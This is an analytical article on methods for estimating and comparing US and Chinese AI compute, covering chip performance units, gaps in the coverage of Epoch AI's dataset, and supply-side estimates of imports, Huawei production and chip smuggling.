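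The article doesn't explain the precision correction behind its range of 120 to 230 EFLOPS. The range implies that the FP16 total was divided by a number between 8 and 16. An A100 does 312 TFLOPS at FP16 and 19.5 at FP64 on its matrix units, a ratio of 16, and the ratio for an H100 is about 15. The lower figure of 120 EFLOPS is therefore reasonable for a country that has mostly A100s and H100s.

No single divisor converts between FP64 and FP16 speeds for China's chips. The H20 has only about 1 TFLOPS at FP64, against 148 at FP16. *HuaWei、NVIDIA 数据中心 AI 算力对比*, a comparison of data centre chips, lists FP64 speeds for the A100 but none for Huawei's 910B.

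ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s and 1.5 million H20s, which together have roughly 283 EFLOPS at FP16. The article's method would convert that to between 18 and 35 EFLOPS at FP64, but the chips' actual FP64 ratings add up to about 5.4. The method therefore overstates the FP64 performance of these chips by a factor of between three and six.

A correct FP64 total would measure China's capacity for work such as climate or nuclear simulation, so it still wouldn't help anyone compare AI compute. Most of the chips in question would add almost nothing to the total because they weren't designed for that work.

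### Where the H100-equivalent fails

H100e measures arithmetic speed, so it is a better measure of capacity for training than for inference. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200 but is "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference".

With a single user, an H20 generates text faster than an H100 because it reads its memory faster. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its memory, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read the model once. An H20 reads 4 terabytes a second and needs 17.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 140 billion operations, takes well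 under a millisecond on either chip.

Companies usually serve many users at once. The chip can then read the parameters once and produce a token for every user, but each user adds more arithmetic. In this example, the H20 is faster up to about 44 users. Beyond that, its arithmetic units limit its speed, and at 300 users the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. The example leaves out the memory each conversation needs, which would slow both chips down and favour the H20. It still shows why neither 0.15 nor 1.2 is the right value of an H20 for every purpose.

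Software is a bigger problem for Chinese chips. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well Huawei's chips and software perform, because independent testers haven't rated them on the same terms as Nvidia's. CAICT reports that engineers at Guangdong Telecom tuned the DeepSeek 671B model for a cluster of Huawei chips and got 2.5 to 4.3 times as much output from each card. Nvidia's chips gain from new software too, but developers have been optimising for them much longer, so a newly installed Nvidia chip probably starts closer to its limit.

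Networking adds to the loss. A cluster of Ascend 910Bs needs about three chips for every H100 it replaces, and more chips have to exchange more data. According to CAICT, a cluster with a good network runs at over 90% of the speed it would reach if speed grew in proportion to the number of chips. CAICT reports 91% for clusters from the Chinese designer Moore Threads, on models with 70 to 130 billion parameters. These results come from well-tuned systems, and an ordinary local computing centre may do worse.

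An analyst who has utilisation figures can correct for these losses by multiplying:

effective H100e = H100e × (share of peak the chip achieves ÷ share of peak an H100 achieves)

Suppose 910Cs achieve 30% of their peak performance in training and H100s achieve 40%. Then 100,000 910Cs, which count as 77,000 H100e before correcting for utilization, provide as much training compute as about 58,000 H100s. No one has published reliable utilization figures for China as a whole, so the corrected number should appear alongside the uncorrected one, not replace it.

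The unit will also become outdated. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have been moving to lower precision. Newer chips such as the B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the H100 has no 4-bit mode, so there is no H100 speed to divide a 4-bit figure by. Companies can also advertise a 4-bit speed that looks twice as high as the 8-bit one. A reader's comment on a ChinaTalk article gives 8 EFLOPS at FP8 and 16 at FP4 for Huawei's Atlas 950 system. The FP8 figure converts to about 4,000 H100e, but using the FP4 figure by mistake would give about 8,000.

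### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP), the unit used in American export rules, multiplies speed by precision, so doubling the speed by halving the precision leaves the score unchanged. This avoids confusion between FP16 and FP8 figures. TPP otherwise has the same weaknesses as H100e because it also measures only peak arithmetic.

TPP can mislead when used as a cut-off. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000, just below the A100's score. An H20 scores about 2,400 and a Hygon K100AI about 3,100. This cut-off would leave out all of China's 1.5 million H20s, even though Chinese companies run models on them every day.

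### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its memory, is the better unit for comparing how much text two countries' chips could generate when memory is the bottleneck. The values below compare each chip's dense FP16 speed and bandwidth with the H100's. The Ascend 910C's bandwidth comes from the same reader's comment, which gives 1,229 terabytes a second for a Huawei system of 384 chips.

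| Chip | FP16 speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 TB/s | 1.2 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 2.0 TB/s | 0.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.79 | 3.2 TB/s | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 4.8 TB/s | 1.4 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.3 | 5.3 TB/s | 1.6 |

Converting by bandwidth instead of arithmetic greatly raises the figures for some parts of China's stock. The 1.5 million H20s equal about 224,000 H100s by arithmetic but about 1.8 million by bandwidth, eight times as many. The bandwidth figure would greatly overstate their value for training, and for services with so many users that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

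Converting to memory bandwidth also requires more information than most countries publish. An EFLOPS of H20s has eight times the bandwidth of an EFLOPS of H100s, so converting China's official total requires knowing the mix of chips. For most national comparisons, bandwidth is therefore a useful second column for chips whose models are known, but not a substitute for H100e.

### Tokens

Some Chinese officials and companies want to measure compute by the tokens it produces. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) reports that CAICT, three telecoms operators and local computing providers launched a scheme at a January summit, as the industry increasingly judges performance by token consumption. Companies already sell access to their models by the token, and the scheme's backers want computing centres to produce economic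 value.

Counting tokens has an advantage in China, because an underused local data centre can report high EFLOPS but few tokens. A token count would therefore be a better guide than EFLOPS to how much people and businesses use AI in each country.

Token output would be a poor guide to a country's computing capacity. A cluster that is training a new model may sell no tokens at all, so a country that devoted most of its chips to research would look weak. Token output also depends heavily on the model. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about a tenth of the arithmetic per token of one with 70 billion, so a country could produce about ten times as many tokens on the same chips by switching to the smaller, less capable model. Different models also split the same text into different numbers of tokens. At the summit, Shanghai still gave its own capacity in the old unit, as more than 120,000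 PFLOPS.

Comparing the token output of two clusters would require running the same model on both, with the same prompt and answer lengths and the same limit on how long users wait. CAICT's two main measures for inference, the tokens produced per second for all users and the time to a complete answer, would suit such a test, but no country publishes national figures measured this way.

You can't convert a cluster's share of token demand to H100e without knowing the model and the number of tokens. For example, *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that the Sugon 8000 cluster could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it did nothing but inference. If its cards resemble Hygon's earlier ones, the cluster has less than 1% of China's AI compute. Both figures could be right, because much of the country's compute is idle, training models or doing other work.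 The cards could also be faster than expected, or the estimate could assume a small model.

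## Checking how much of each country a dataset covers

Two countries' totals can be in the same unit and still give the wrong ratio if one includes most of the country's chips and the other includes only a few. Datasets that researchers build by searching for individual systems are particularly prone to this, because the searches always miss some. The most widely quoted comparison of American and Chinese AI compute comes from such a dataset. According to Epoch AI, the United States had 74.5% of the dataset's total performance in May 2025 and China had 14.1%. People usually quote these shares as about 75% and 15%, or 5 to 1.

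Pilz, Sanders and colleagues introduced the dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. The 5 to 1 ratio is therefore right only if the two countries' shares of the missing 80–90% are in roughly the same ratio.

### How the researchers found systems

Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. They used GPT-4o to extract possible systems from more than 20,000 web pages and had about 2,500 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked these by hand and added systems from the Top500, records of large training runs and published lists of Chinese machines. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in mainland China and Hong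 Kong.

A system qualified for the dataset if it had chips suited to AI, was on a single campus, and had at least 1% of the peak performance of the largest system known when the system started running. The threshold rose as the largest systems grew, reaching about 2,000 H100e by March 2025. This rule excludes more of the chips in a country that spreads them over many small sites than in a country with a few huge ones.

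The researchers cut 825 entries to 470 for their analysis. They dropped 113 planned systems, 99 that fell outside the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might span several sites and 15 whose existence was too doubtful. These filters can remove real chips. For example, the researchers thought the Chinese developer DeepSeek probably owned 30,000 H20 chips, but left them out because they might not all be in one place.

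Epoch AI hides most details of the Chinese systems in the public version of the dataset. It removes their names and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, to protect its sources and to make owners less likely to take information down. Pilz and colleagues also don't disclose how they find Chinese systems. They note that some Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports were later redacted or replaced with malware.

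Rounding can change a single entry a lot. A cluster of 1,490 chips would appear as 1,000 and one of 1,510 as 2,000. These errors partly cancel when an analyst adds up many systems, but a few large clusters make up much of any national total. The missing names are a bigger problem, because without them outsiders can't trace a Chinese entry to its source or tell whether two entries describe the same site.

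### Which chips and companies are missing

Pilz and colleagues estimated coverage by comparing the number of chips in their dataset with public estimates of how many had been made by the end of 2024.

| Chip | Estimated production | In the dataset | Published coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 20–37% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
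| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | none | 0% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | over 200,000 | 2,000 | under 1.5% |

The last two rows cover chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Pilz and colleagues put their coverage of these chips at about 2%, but 2,000 out of at least 1.2 million is less than 0.2%. The coverage given in the H100 row also doesn't quite match its counts, which give 18–33%.

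Coverage depends heavily on who has a reason to publicise a system. Nvidia and AMD want to attract customers, so they advertise successful projects. Google mostly uses its TPUs itself, so it has little to gain from announcing where they are. Coverage also varies among companies that buy Nvidia chips. The dataset includes 43% of the H100s that Meta reportedly owned, about 20% of Microsoft's, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. For Amazon, the paper gives 10% in one place and 0% in another.

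Epoch AI uses the researchers' average for eight companies, about 15%, as its coverage of major American companies. But two of the eight, ByteDance (3% coverage) and Tencent (none), are Chinese. The six American companies had 1.55–1.93 million of these chips, and the dataset includes about 332,000 of them, or 17–21%.

Counting Google's own chips brings the American figure back down. If its 4 million TPUs averaged a fifth of an H100 each, they would add 800,000 H100e to the six companies' holdings but only 19,000 to the dataset's total, and coverage would fall to 13–15%. So 15% is a reasonable estimate of American coverage, but it could easily be several points too high or too low.

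### Checking China separately

For China, Pilz and colleagues could compare their total with IDC's estimate of all the country's 16-bit compute.

| End of | Dataset (EFLOPS) | IDC (EFLOPS) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10.5 | 75 | 14% |
| 2021 | 18.8 | 155 | 12% |
| 2022 | 34.6 | 260 | 13% |
| 2023 | 41.8 | 417 | 10% |
| 2024 | 146 | 725 | 20% |

The dataset covers 20% of China's compute but almost none of the chips that Nvidia made for China, probably because many Chinese owners announce a system's performance without naming its chips. These systems count towards the national total but not towards any type of chip. Coverage of the systems that meet the dataset's definition should be somewhat above 20%, because IDC also counts clusters too small to qualify.

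Chinese compute in the dataset grew 3.5-fold during 2024, while IDC's total grew only 1.7-fold. If IDC is right, the dataset's coverage of China about doubled that year, so the dataset overstates China's growth by a factor of about two because it included a larger share of the country's systems.

### Correcting the ratio

The compute that a dataset records for a country is the country's true compute multiplied by the dataset's coverage of it. Dividing the recorded figure by the coverage therefore gives an estimate of the true figure. Doing this for both countries and taking the ratio gives:

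true US–China ratio = observed ratio × (Chinese coverage ÷ US coverage)

Lower Chinese coverage means that more Chinese compute is missing, so the true American lead is smaller than the observed one. Starting from 5 to 1:

| Chinese coverage compared with US coverage | Example | True ratio |
|---|---|---|
| half | 10% and 20% | 2.5 to 1 |
| equal | 15% and 15% | 5 to 1 |
| double | 20% and 10% | 10 to 1 |

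All three examples stay within the 10–20% range that Pilz and colleagues give for the whole dataset. An analyst who knew only that overall range couldn't tell a lead of 2.5 to 1 from a lead of 10 to 1.

Epoch AI separately estimates the dataset's coverage at about 15% for major American companies and 20% for China. Adjusting the dataset's 5-to-1 American lead for these shares gives 5 × 20 ÷ 15, or about 6.7 to 1 (7 to 1 with unrounded shares). If coverage of the American companies is 17–21%, the lead is between 4.7 and 5.9 to 1. Replacing IDC's total with the Chinese ministry's 748 EFLOPS for March 2025 raises Chinese coverage to 25% and the lead to about 8 to 1. The true lead in early 2025 was therefore probably between 5 and 8 to 1, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of about 7 to 1 from chip sales.

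The coverage figures need to be from the same date as the ratio. Using China's 10% coverage from 2023 with the 2025 ratio would give 3.3 to 1, which is too low because the dataset included many more Chinese systems by 2025.

The observed ratio can also be wrong. Pilz and colleagues give 850,000 H100e for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7 to 1, but then describe the American total as almost nine times China's. Their 16-bit totals, 910 and 190 EFLOPS, give 4.8 to 1. The gap between the H100e and 16-bit ratios probably comes from missing data, because these H100e figures are based on the H100's 8-bit speed, and a Chinese system whose owner published only a 16-bit speed would count at about half its real size. The 16-bit ratio is therefore the safer one to correct.

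### Is the dataset "broadly representative"?

Pilz and colleagues believe that the overall distribution in their dataset is "broadly representative", despite the uneven coverage. The best argument for this is that they estimate fairly similar coverage for the United States and China. The dataset also has a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest known training runs and about two-thirds of the large Chinese ones, so it doesn't seem to miss China's most important systems more often than America's.

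However, the researchers measured the two coverage figures in different ways. The American one compares counts of chips at a few companies, while the Chinese one compares operations per second across the whole country. Neither includes much of the computing power from the chips that are hardest to find, such as Google's TPUs or smuggled Nvidia chips. Some of the searches also named the V100, A100 and H100, which could favour countries where those chips are common. Nobody checked coverage for any other country, so the 4.8% share for the European Union is less certain than the American and Chinese shares.

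Epoch AI warns that a country's share could easily be off by five or more percentage points. Moving five points from the United States to China would cut the ratio to 3.6 to 1, and moving five points the other way would raise it to 8.7 to 1. The dataset is representative enough to show that the United States was first and China second, but not to show whether the United States had four times as much compute as China or eight times as much.

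### How the Federal Reserve used the data

Economists at the US Federal Reserve have used the dataset in at least two notes. Haag (2025) wrote in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* that the United States controlled an estimated 74% of "global high-end AI compute" and China 14%. Haag gave the dataset's 10–20% coverage in a note to the chart and discussed the unreliable Chinese data in an appendix. Anyone who quotes only the main sentence therefore presents a share of the sample as a share of the world total. The word "controlling" also suggests ownership, although the dataset classifies systems by location.

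De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (February 2026) were more careful in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. They labelled the Chinese values as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information. But the American values are also far below the true total. Labelling only the Chinese ones could lead readers to think the real American lead is smaller than the chart shows, while Epoch AI's coverage estimates suggest it is larger.

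The economists also added up every system in the database instead of using the filtered set. Their monthly totals for July 2025, in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*, are 1,401 EFLOPS for the United States and 359 for China, a ratio of 3.9 to 1. Their December 2024 total for China is 349 EFLOPS, more than twice the 146 that Pilz and colleagues found after filtering.

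Some of the extra compute was almost certainly counted twice. The American total rises by 198 EFLOPS in February 2025, exactly the full performance of xAI's 200,000-chip Colossus after its second phase, but the total should already have included the chips from the first phase. The Chinese values could contain similar duplicates, so they aren't strict lower bounds, although they are still well below China's official total.

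A single doubtful entry can make up much of a country's planned compute. About half of the 40,867 EFLOPS that the chart gives for the United States in 2030 seems to come from one Meta campus, which Epoch AI's database labels "Unlikely" and describes as a rumour.

A coverage estimate applies only to the version of the total it was calculated for. For example, dividing the unfiltered 349 EFLOPS by 20% would put China at 1,745 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, more than twice the ministry's figure three months later.

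### Did China's share really reach 40%?

Pilz and colleagues found that China's share of the dataset grew from about 20% at the start of 2019 to about 40% in early 2022, then fell to 15% by March 2025. They could not tell whether the rise was real or a result of the dataset's low coverage.

The data include so few systems that one machine could move a country's share by several percentage points. In the Federal Reserve's totals, Chinese compute rises from 12.6 to 18.6 EFLOPS in March 2021. Most or all of that increase probably comes from Sunway OceanLight, a supercomputer with a 16-bit peak of 5.95 EFLOPS. Pilz and colleagues weren't sure it belonged in the dataset, because its processors mainly do the work of ordinary CPUs. Leaving it out would lower China's share of the Federal Reserve's January 2022 total from 37% to 31%.

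The other difficulty is that nobody has estimated American coverage for those years. The comparison with IDC puts Chinese coverage at a steady 12–14% from 2020 to 2022, so better searching in China probably didn't cause the rise, but poor coverage of the United States could have. The Federal Reserve's totals for January 2022 are almost equal, at 28 EFLOPS for the United States and 27 for China. If American coverage was half as good as Chinese coverage, the true American total was about twice China's. China's share would then have been about 27%, assuming coverage of other countries matched China's.

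This is plausible, because companies were building more of the large systems and tend to disclose less than governments. But it is equally possible that China really caught up for a while, before American companies began buying H100s in large numbers.

### Citing the dataset after its retirement

Epoch AI retired the dataset in 2026 and now labels it "deprecated". The shares can still be used as a record of what the researchers had found by May 2025, but they no longer describe the present. According to Epoch AI, the world's 8-bit AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so more than 60% of the compute in existence that month was less than a year old. A writer who cites the 75% and 15% figures should give their date and explain that they are shares of a dataset that covered 10–20% of world capacity.

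The database that replaced it covers far more compute but is worse for comparing countries. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts its coverage at 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79%. Most of its sites are in the United States, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, counts only three Chinese sites out of 86 and attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

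Higher overall coverage can therefore make the raw ratio less accurate. Suppose the true American lead is 7 to 1, and the new database covers 60% of American compute but only 10% of Chinese compute. Adding up its sites would give a lead of 42 to 1. Correcting this requires separate coverage figures for the United States and China, but the 46% is an estimate for the whole world.

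## Estimating China's compute from chip supply

Datasets of individual sites miss most Chinese compute because many owners never announce what they have built. Chips are easier to track than buildings because most steps in making, selling and shipping them leave records. An analyst can therefore estimate China's compute without locating data centres, by adding up the chips that reached the country.

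The calculation uses an accounting identity:

chips in China = legal imports + domestic production + smuggled chips − retirements

Each term is a running total up to a chosen date, in H100e. The identity assumes that China exports almost none of the AI chips it makes. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad aren't in China, so they need a separate line for remote access. With that line added, the total is roughly the compute that Chinese companies use, rather than the compute located in China.

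In April 2026 ChinaTalk published estimates for every term except retirements:

| Term | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | sellers' financial filings |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | company reports, Epoch AI's data on Huawei |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | a simulation based on indictments and press reports |
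| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | a simulation based on known projects and tenders |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Estimates of China's compute are much more uncertain for some sources than for others. The high estimate is about 1.4 times the low estimate for legal imports, 2 times for domestic production, 3 times for remote access and 7 times for smuggling.

### Legal imports and dead chips

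Legal imports are the least uncertain part of the estimate because the sellers, mainly Nvidia and AMD, are public companies that report their revenue. Most of the remaining uncertainty about legal imports comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the October 2022 export controls without saying how many went to China. Nvidia designed its later legal models specifically for Chinese buyers, so nearly all of their sales belong in the Chinese total.

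| Chip | Legal Chinese purchases | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips, which kept it legal to export to China until October 2023. China bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice as much compute from them.

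The figure for legal imports could change quickly. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for Chinese customers by early March 2026, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. An H200 counts as one H100e, so the whole batch would raise legal imports by more than half. ChinaTalk leaves these chips out because the orders were unconfirmed. An updated estimate would need the number that arrived in China, which can't be inferred from the number made.

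ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so its figures cover all the chips China has acquired, not just those that still work. The error is probably small because most of the compute comes from recent chips. If every A100 and A800 in the table had failed, the compute inside China would fall by about 100,000 H100e, or 5–6%. Failures may matter more for smuggled chips, since Nvidia doesn't service them and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

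### Domestic production

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate for domestic chips, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Nine smaller designers account for the rest. The largest is T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, whose estimated 470,000 chips amount to only 70,500 H100e. ChinaTalk's counts for several of the smaller designers stop in mid-2025, and it leaves out the smallest companies, so its total for smaller designers is probably a little low.

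ChinaTalk's Huawei numbers come from Epoch AI and are at least consistent with Epoch AI's other work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025. If ChinaTalk's count ends that year, about 450,000 of its 1.25 million Ascends date from 2024. Output would then have grown about 1.8-fold in 2025, close to the growth Epoch AI expects for 2026.

Memory offers a more independent check. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor, and China makes very little of it. Epoch AI therefore estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available for each model:

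| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

The total is 1.5 million chips, or about 880,000 H100e. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship the same number of chips. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 750,000 in the top row comes from another press report about Huawei's plans. Half of the estimate may therefore also come from Huawei.

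About a third of the 1.5 million chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and these chips account for around 40% of the compute. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so extrapolating from Huawei's recent growth would be risky. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Foreign parts in domestic chips could also lead to double counting. An Ascend with a smuggled memory stack is still a domestic chip, so its compute belongs in the domestic term. The smuggling term should cover only finished AI chips.

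Huawei's expected 2026 output of 880,000 H100e is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's total for all domestic production up to spring 2026. Cumulative domestic production could therefore be close to twice ChinaTalk's figure by the end of the year. Huawei's expected output is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

### Smuggling estimated from both ends

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount smuggled twice, once from evidence at each end of that route.

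For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed the cases in indictments and investigative reporting from 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases make up almost 90% of the compute. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, or about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. The missing 50,000 amount to about 111,000 H100e.

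These are allegations, and some of the chips may not have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, although other passages suggest that more than half of the total went there. Epoch AI assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did.

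Most smuggling probably goes undetected, so Epoch AI scales the result up:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

A simplified version shows how much depends on the last term. Suppose that three-quarters of the Supermicro compute, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest reached China, which gives about 192,000 H100e. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that 80% of what the reports allege is accurate, which reduces the figure to about 153,000. The estimate then depends on the detection rate:

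| Share of smuggling detected | Smuggled compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 260,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's full diversion model has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate produces almost the same range.

There is little direct evidence for the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion, where about 25% of cases are detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% are. Epoch AI argues that the rate for chips should be higher than for some other illegal trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10–80%, while a note gives 10–60%. The difference affects only the low end of the smuggling estimate.

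The detection rate also has to measure the share of smuggled compute found, rather than the share of schemes. Large schemes attract more attention, so investigators could have missed most smugglers and still found much of the compute, which would favour a lower total. But some investigations are still secret, which would favour a higher one. The Supermicro case stayed secret for a long time after American officials put a hold on shipments to the company involved.

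### The resale market

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so resellers there can advertise openly and journalists can interview them. For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through resellers.

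The inputs for 2024 are 38 to 150 resellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of these ranges, 75 resellers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. Direct imports would bring the total to about 146,000. The full model also allows for a few very large sellers, which raises the average. For example, a single reseller reportedly sold nearly $400 million in chips during the American ban on H20 sales from April to July 2025.

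The resale model gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combines the two models by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion model because its evidence includes specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, despite the extra weight on diversion, because both models include a small chance of very high values and averaging raises the median. Averaging also narrows the range, so the combined low estimate of 290,000 is above the low end of both models.

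That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two models are independent. The overlap in named cases is small, about 3% of the alleged diversion. But the resellers that the Financial Times investigated during the H20 ban often sold Supermicro servers, so the largest diversion case and the largest resale report may describe some of the same chips. An analyst who doubts that the errors are independent could reasonably use 180,000 as the low estimate.

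### How the smuggling estimates compare

CNAS made the estimate for 2024 that both later estimates build on. ChinaTalk adopted that figure for 2024 and made its own estimate for 2025. The figures below are medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 159,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

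Much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, while Epoch AI assumes a larger share of H100s and H200s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and faster B200s and B300s.

ChinaTalk rounded the CNAS figure to 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100e. With the CNAS mix of chips, ChinaTalk's two-year total would be about 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000. Confusing chips with H100e can cause larger errors when the chips are newer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. That estimate could be Epoch AI's count of 466,000 chips, which equals 663,000 H100e, or ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e mislabeled as chips.

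Two of the three estimates draw on the third, so their overlap doesn't confirm them. ChinaTalk starts from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS assumptions about how many resellers there were and how much they sold. New evidence can also change the results substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro case became public, and adding the case raised it by 30%.

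If Epoch AI's high estimate is correct, more than half of the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was smuggled. Using Epoch AI's median instead of ChinaTalk's smuggling figure raises the total inside China only from 1.8 million to 2.0 million H100e.

### Mirror statistics and the Malaysian gap

Trade records offer another way to look for smuggled chips. When goods move between countries, the exporter's and importer's customs services each record the shipment. Comparing the two sets of records, known as mirror statistics, can reveal trade that one side missed.

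In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because an importer has little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, but an exporter in Malaysia needs to hide them from officials who enforce export controls.

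A recent seizure shows how servers can be missing from Malaysia's trade records. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officers found 30 AI servers in the free trade zone at the country's main airport, in a shipment declared as electric components. The servers were in transit from one Asian country to another. Officers had seized 72 more in the same zone in June. If such a shipment reached China and the buyer declared it correctly, the servers would appear in China's trade records but not in Malaysia's.

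The cases in Epoch AI's smuggling report suggest that $1 billion buys roughly 40,000 to 65,000 H100e, depending on the chips and the price. If the whole gap consisted of restricted chips, it would come to 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about a fifth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling. Adding this to the smuggling estimate would probably count some chips twice.

Several innocent explanations could account for part of the gap:

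- **Hong Kong.** A Malaysian exporter may sell servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which then sends them to the mainland. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, while China could record an import of Malaysian origin.
- **Goods in transit.** Export statistics often leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone.
- **Legal servers.** The customs category includes ordinary servers without AI chips. Until April 2025, it could also have included servers with H20s, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China.
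- **Different categories.** One customs service may record as parts what the other records as complete machines.
- **Freight and insurance.** Import values usually include these costs and export values don't. This can't explain much here, since the Chinese figure is more than six times the Malaysian one.

Hong Kong is the easiest of these to test. Counting Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong together with those to the mainland would show how much of the gap this route could explain at most. Malaysia introduced permits for exporting and transshipping American AI chips in 2025, so a gap that widened afterwards would look more like concealment than a difference in record-keeping.

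Large shipments into Malaysia are much weaker evidence of smuggling. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025. Malaysia was building data centres at the time, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* also points to buyers stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned American limit on chip exports that the government never enforced. The $3.2 billion gap over two years is only about half of those four months of imports, so most of the chips probably did not go to China.

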